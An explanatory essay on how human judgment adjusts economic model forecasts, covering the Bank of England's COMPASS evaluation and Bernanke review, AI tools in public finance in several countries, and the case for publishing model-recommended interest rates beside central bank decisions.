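The officials were right that the model's forecast was too low, but they raised it too much. An adjustment reduces the error only if it is in the right direction and less than twice the model's error. Here, any increase of less than 0.2 percentage points would have helped. If the office recorded only the published 2.5%, it would know that the forecast was too high but not that the adjustment had caused most of the error.

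One forecast is weak evidence about the officials' judgment, however. Three more invented quarters change the picture:

| Model | Adjustment | Published | Outcome | Model's miss | Published miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | +0.4 | 2.5 | 2.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| 2.3 | +0.4 | 2.7 | 2.9 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 2.6 | +0.3 | 2.9 | 2.8 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 2.4 | +0.1 | 2.5 | 2.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

The adjustments made two forecasts better and two worse, but they reduced the average miss from 0.25 to 0.20 because they helped most when the model was furthest off. With enough records, an office can also estimate whether its adjustments are the right size by fitting

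*outcome* − *model's forecast* = *b* × *adjustment*

If *b* is 1, the adjustments are about right on average. If it is 0.5, officials should halve them. Below 0.5, leaving the model alone would be better than making the full adjustments, at least when the office measures accuracy by squared errors. In the table, *b* is about 0.8, so slightly smaller adjustments would have worked better, but four quarters are far too few to rely on. Even ten years of quarterly forecasts contain less information than they appear to, because three-year forecasts made one quarter apart cover mostly the same events.

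### What judgment added at the Bank of England

The Bank's 2026 evaluation compares its published forecasts from 2015 to 2025 with what COMPASS would have produced alone. The table shows COMPASS's typical error divided by the Bank's, so a figure above 1 means the published forecast was more accurate.

| | Current quarter | One year ahead | Two years ahead | Three years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
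| Inflation | 3.1 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| GDP growth | 2.8 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Wage growth | 1.1 | 1.9 | 1.1 | 1.0 |

The published forecasts were much better for current inflation and GDP, and clearly better for wages a year ahead. The extra work by staff and committee did little or nothing to improve forecasts two and three years ahead. This is disappointing because interest rates affect inflation more over the following one or two years than in the next few months.

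Part of the published forecast's advantage in the current quarter comes from fresher information rather than judgment, because the forecast also uses short-term models that take in surveys and monthly data. But the Bank of England credits staff judgment with much better short-term GDP forecasts during the pandemic, when lockdowns made past patterns a poor guide.

Simpler methods were sometimes more accurate. For unemployment in the current quarter, a model that used only the past unemployment rate had typical errors about 30% as large as the Bank's. The repeated extensions of the furlough scheme explain part of that gap, but the Bank's errors were relatively large at other times too.

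This comparison may slightly overstate COMPASS's accuracy. Staff ran the model afterwards, using only the data available at the time of each forecast, but they used an improved version whose treatment of energy reflects what they learned from the recent price shock. The comparison is also between the entire process and the model, so it cannot show which adjustments helped. A better design uses model forecasts that staff saved before they made their adjustments. *Real-time forecasting for monetary policy analysis* does this for Sweden's central bank, the Riksbank, comparing its published forecasts from 2007 to 2013 with model forecasts that fed into them at the time.

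Neither models nor judgment could have prevented some errors. Inflation peaked at 11.1% in late 2022, more than eight percentage points above the mid-2021 forecasts, and the Bank attributes about half of that miss to later rises in energy prices. Outside forecasters missed it as well. Bernanke found a correlation of 0.97 between the errors in the Bank's one-year inflation forecasts and the errors in the average forecast of a large outside panel. Averaging two equally accurate forecasts with errors this highly correlated would reduce the typical error by less than 1%, so asking more forecasters would hardly have helped.

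### Bernanke's recommendations and what followed

Bernanke found the Bank's recent forecasts about as accurate as those of other central banks, but he criticised its tools most strongly. Some software was out of date, staff moved results between models by hand, and COMPASS had serious shortcomings. His first four recommendations were to modernise the data systems, maintain the models properly, replace or thoroughly overhaul COMPASS, and improve how the models represent wages, energy, finance and expected inflation.

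The fifth concerns judgment most directly. When staff start from the last forecast and make small changes, and officials correct a model's errors by hand, they may not notice that the economy has changed or that the model is wrong. A committee that adds 0.4 points to the wage forecast every quarter is compensating for a fault in the model that perhaps should be fixed. Bernanke wanted staff to identify significant errors and their causes, and to discuss any variable whose forecast consistently depends on adjustments from outside the models.

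He also recommended that the Bank regularly use alternative scenarios, such as higher energy prices or a different interest rate. The Bank could use some of them to work out how much of its past errors came from judgment, outside assumptions and other causes. He advised it to publish the most informative scenarios, give less prominence to the central forecast, shorten its policy summary and drop its fan charts, which show a range of possible outcomes around the forecast. His remaining recommendations were to let staff earn promotion without changing jobs, so that they can build expertise, and to introduce the reforms in stages, starting with the tools.

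The Bank of England (2024) accepted all twelve of Ben Bernanke's recommendations on the day he published them, and admitted that it had struggled to balance models and human judgment during the recent shocks. Its forecast used to represent the committee's "best collective judgement" but has since become a projection that a majority considers a reasonable baseline. Members can agree on such a projection more easily, but it is harder to hold any of them responsible for the numbers.

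The Bank has kept an updated version of COMPASS as its central framework. The 2026 evaluation resulted from the review, and the Bank published the code and data with it, so outsiders can repeat the comparisons.

The Bank of England is still changing how it presents the outlook. Taylor (2026) noted in *Central reservations*, a speech he gave as a member of its Monetary Policy Committee, that the April 2026 report contained three scenarios and no central forecast. The Bank's *Monetary Policy Report July 2026* (2026) has a central projection again, along with scenarios and simulations of interest rate policy. Pill, the Bank's chief economist, had warned in October 2025, in *Evolving UK monetary policy in an evolving world*, that the reform would have no clear end. He called it a "wicked problem", one that people can make progress on but never completely solve.

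### Systems in Sweden, Korea and France

Machine learning could improve the first step, the model's forecast. Sweden's National Financial Management Authority has built an application that forecasts GDP and shows how much each variable contributed over time, a form of after-the-fact explanation. The agency's account on OECD OPSI, a site that collects public-sector innovations, describes work by officials, AI researchers, consultants and paid students in its data lab. The OECD reports that the model outperforms Sweden's official forecasts from before the pandemic.

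That is encouraging, but those were calm years. The Bank of England's forecasts of inflation a year ahead were typically off by 0.6 percentage points in 2015–19 and by 3.7 in 2022–25, so a method's record in the first period is a poor guide to how it would perform in the second.

Machine learning also performed well in two other Swedish studies. *AI-based forecasting in Sweden*, which the Riksbank published, used 120 economic and financial variables and found that random forests and neural networks beat standard statistical models, especially for inflation. Jönsson (2025), in *Forecasting Quarterly GDP Growth Rates Using Machine Learning Methods*, reached a similar result for GDP using business and consumer surveys. Both studies compared models only with other models, but a ministry deciding whether its officials should keep adjusting forecasts would also need to know how the new models compare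 with the adjusted forecasts.

South Korea uses AI across a much wider system, dBrain+, which handles budgeting, funds, debt and performance evaluation. It exchanges data with 63 systems at 46 institutions, including the tax service and the central bank. One module scans economic and financial data for risks and supplies indicators to officials who make spending decisions. The OECD describes these functions in detail but does not report how many risks the system caught early, how many warnings were false or whether anyone changed a budget because of a warning.

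France has published more about its warning system for municipal finances. The tax agency trained a model on four years of data to predict which municipalities would be in difficulty in the fifth. In a 2022 experiment with 2,500 municipalities, the model flagged about 1,000 (40%). The agency's older algorithm had not detected about 170 of these (17%).

The 170 may be struggling towns that the old algorithm missed, or they may be false alarms. To find out, the agency would have to compare the predictions with the towns' later accounts. It should also count any struggling towns that the old algorithm flagged and the new model missed. A false alarm probably does little harm here, because it leads to advice, and a mayor is better placed than a claimant to tell the ministry it has made a mistake.

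France's finance ministry also uses a language model to summarise parliamentary amendments during the budget debate. The model summarised 94% of 5,400 amendments in ten minutes, with an error rate of 5–10%, according to the OECD's *Using Artificial Intelligence in Public Financial Management* (2025). At that rate, about 250 to 500 summaries were faulty. These errors do little harm if officials use the summaries to sort amendments by subject, but an official who advises a minister to reject an amendment should read the original.

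Brazil's treasury provides one of the few before-and-after figures. A model that sorts local government spending into standard categories cut the work from 1,000 hours to eight, with 97% accuracy. But the eight hours don't include the time staff need to find and correct the other 3%.

The OECD calls the impact of AI in public finance "elusive". Many ministries expect large gains in productivity, but public studies of costs are rare and assessments of results are often anecdotal. Some agencies don't collect the evidence, and others don't publish it because their projects are still pilots. The OECD recommends tracking a project's full costs and comparing results before and after. The comparison would be fairly easy for a forecasting tool, because the ministry only needs to save the old method's forecast beside the new one and wait for the actual figures.

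### Central banks and AI

Central banks are interested in AI mainly as a source of information for their decisions. Only 5% of those surveyed in late 2024 said they were not discussing it for internal use, according to *The use of artificial intelligence for policy purposes* (2025), a report to the G20 by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks. Typical uses are estimating current GDP before the official figures appear and measuring expected inflation from social media posts. The BIS has also trained language models on central bank speeches and papers, which raised their accuracy on specialist vocabulary from 50–60% to about 90%.

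The BIS favours checking data with a model that flags suspicious entries and experts who review them and use the results to improve the model. It also reports that the simple rules banks now use to monitor payments often produce alerts about possible money laundering that are false in 95% or more of cases.

The Bank of Canada uses an AI system to look for anomalies in the data financial institutions send to regulators. In *Integrating Non-traditional Data and AI into Central Banking*, Chapman, Desai and colleagues (2026), writing in a personal capacity, support wider use of such tools but warn of opaque models, bias and too much reliance on automated decisions. They want central banks to validate models rigorously and keep humans in charge of oversight.

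They also note that old results are hard to reproduce once developers retrain a tool, which is a reason to store each forecast on the day the model makes it. A language model trained on news from 2022 may appear to forecast that year's inflation very well by repeating information from its training data, so a fair test has to use events from after its training ended.

### Publishing a model's recommendation beside the decision

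A central bank could go further and publish the interest rate that a model recommends next to the one the committee chose. The Bank of England already does something similar. Its *Monetary Policy Report February 2026* (2026) records a 5–4 vote to keep the rate at 3.75% and includes model-based policy simulations in an annex. The simulations give readers a figure to compare with the committee's choice, though they don't amount to a recommendation.

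The main argument for publication is that it would make departures from the model visible. If the committee set a lower rate than the model recommended at 14 of its 16 meetings over two years, members of parliament could ask why. The committee might have good reasons, but at present outsiders may not know that it departed from the model. Publication would also give outsiders the evidence much sooner, since transcripts of the committee's meetings usually stay closed for eight years, according to a hearing with Bernanke in the UK Parliament.

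Publication could also help people anticipate the central bank's decisions. Bernanke argues for publishing scenarios partly because they show how policy would change if the economy took a different course. Including a model's recommendation for each scenario would make that information more specific.

However, traders might treat the model's figure as a hint about the next decision, and mortgage rates could move because of a number that no committee member supports. The Bank of England uses market interest rates in its forecasts partly so that nobody mistakes the assumed path for one the committee endorses. Some central banks accept a greater risk of this kind by publishing forecasts of their own interest rates, as the Riksbank did in 2007–13. Bernanke left open whether the Bank of England should do the same.

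Committee members might also follow the model to avoid explaining a different choice, like the official who must write a memo for every override. That would be especially harmful in a crisis, when members may know about a bank failure or a new tax that the model does not include. They could reduce the pressure to follow the model by writing down their preferred rate before they see the model's.

A less obvious difficulty is that the recommendation contains value judgments. A simple rule shows how:

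*rate* = 1 + *inflation* + 0.5 × (*inflation* − 2) − *w* × *shortfall in output*

Here 1 is the assumed normal interest rate after inflation, 2 is the inflation target and *w* is how much the central bank cares about output below capacity. If inflation is 3% and output is 1% below capacity, the rule gives 4% when *w* is 0.5 and 3.5% when *w* is 1. Someone has to choose *w*, and publishing only the 4% would make that choice look like a technical result.

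The recommendation is also much harder to check than a forecast. Suppose the model recommends 4.25%, the committee sets 3.75%, and inflation eighteen months later is 2.6%. Nobody can observe what inflation would have been at 4.25%. An analyst can estimate it only with another model, which may share the first one's mistakes.

These objections seem stronger against publishing a single number than against publishing anything. A central bank could publish the results of several rules with different values of *w*, and the committee could briefly explain any decision that falls outside their range. The bank should fix the rules in advance so that staff can't adjust them to match the vote. If it still worried about market reactions, it could delay publication by a few months, and parliament would still get the record more than seven years before the transcripts.
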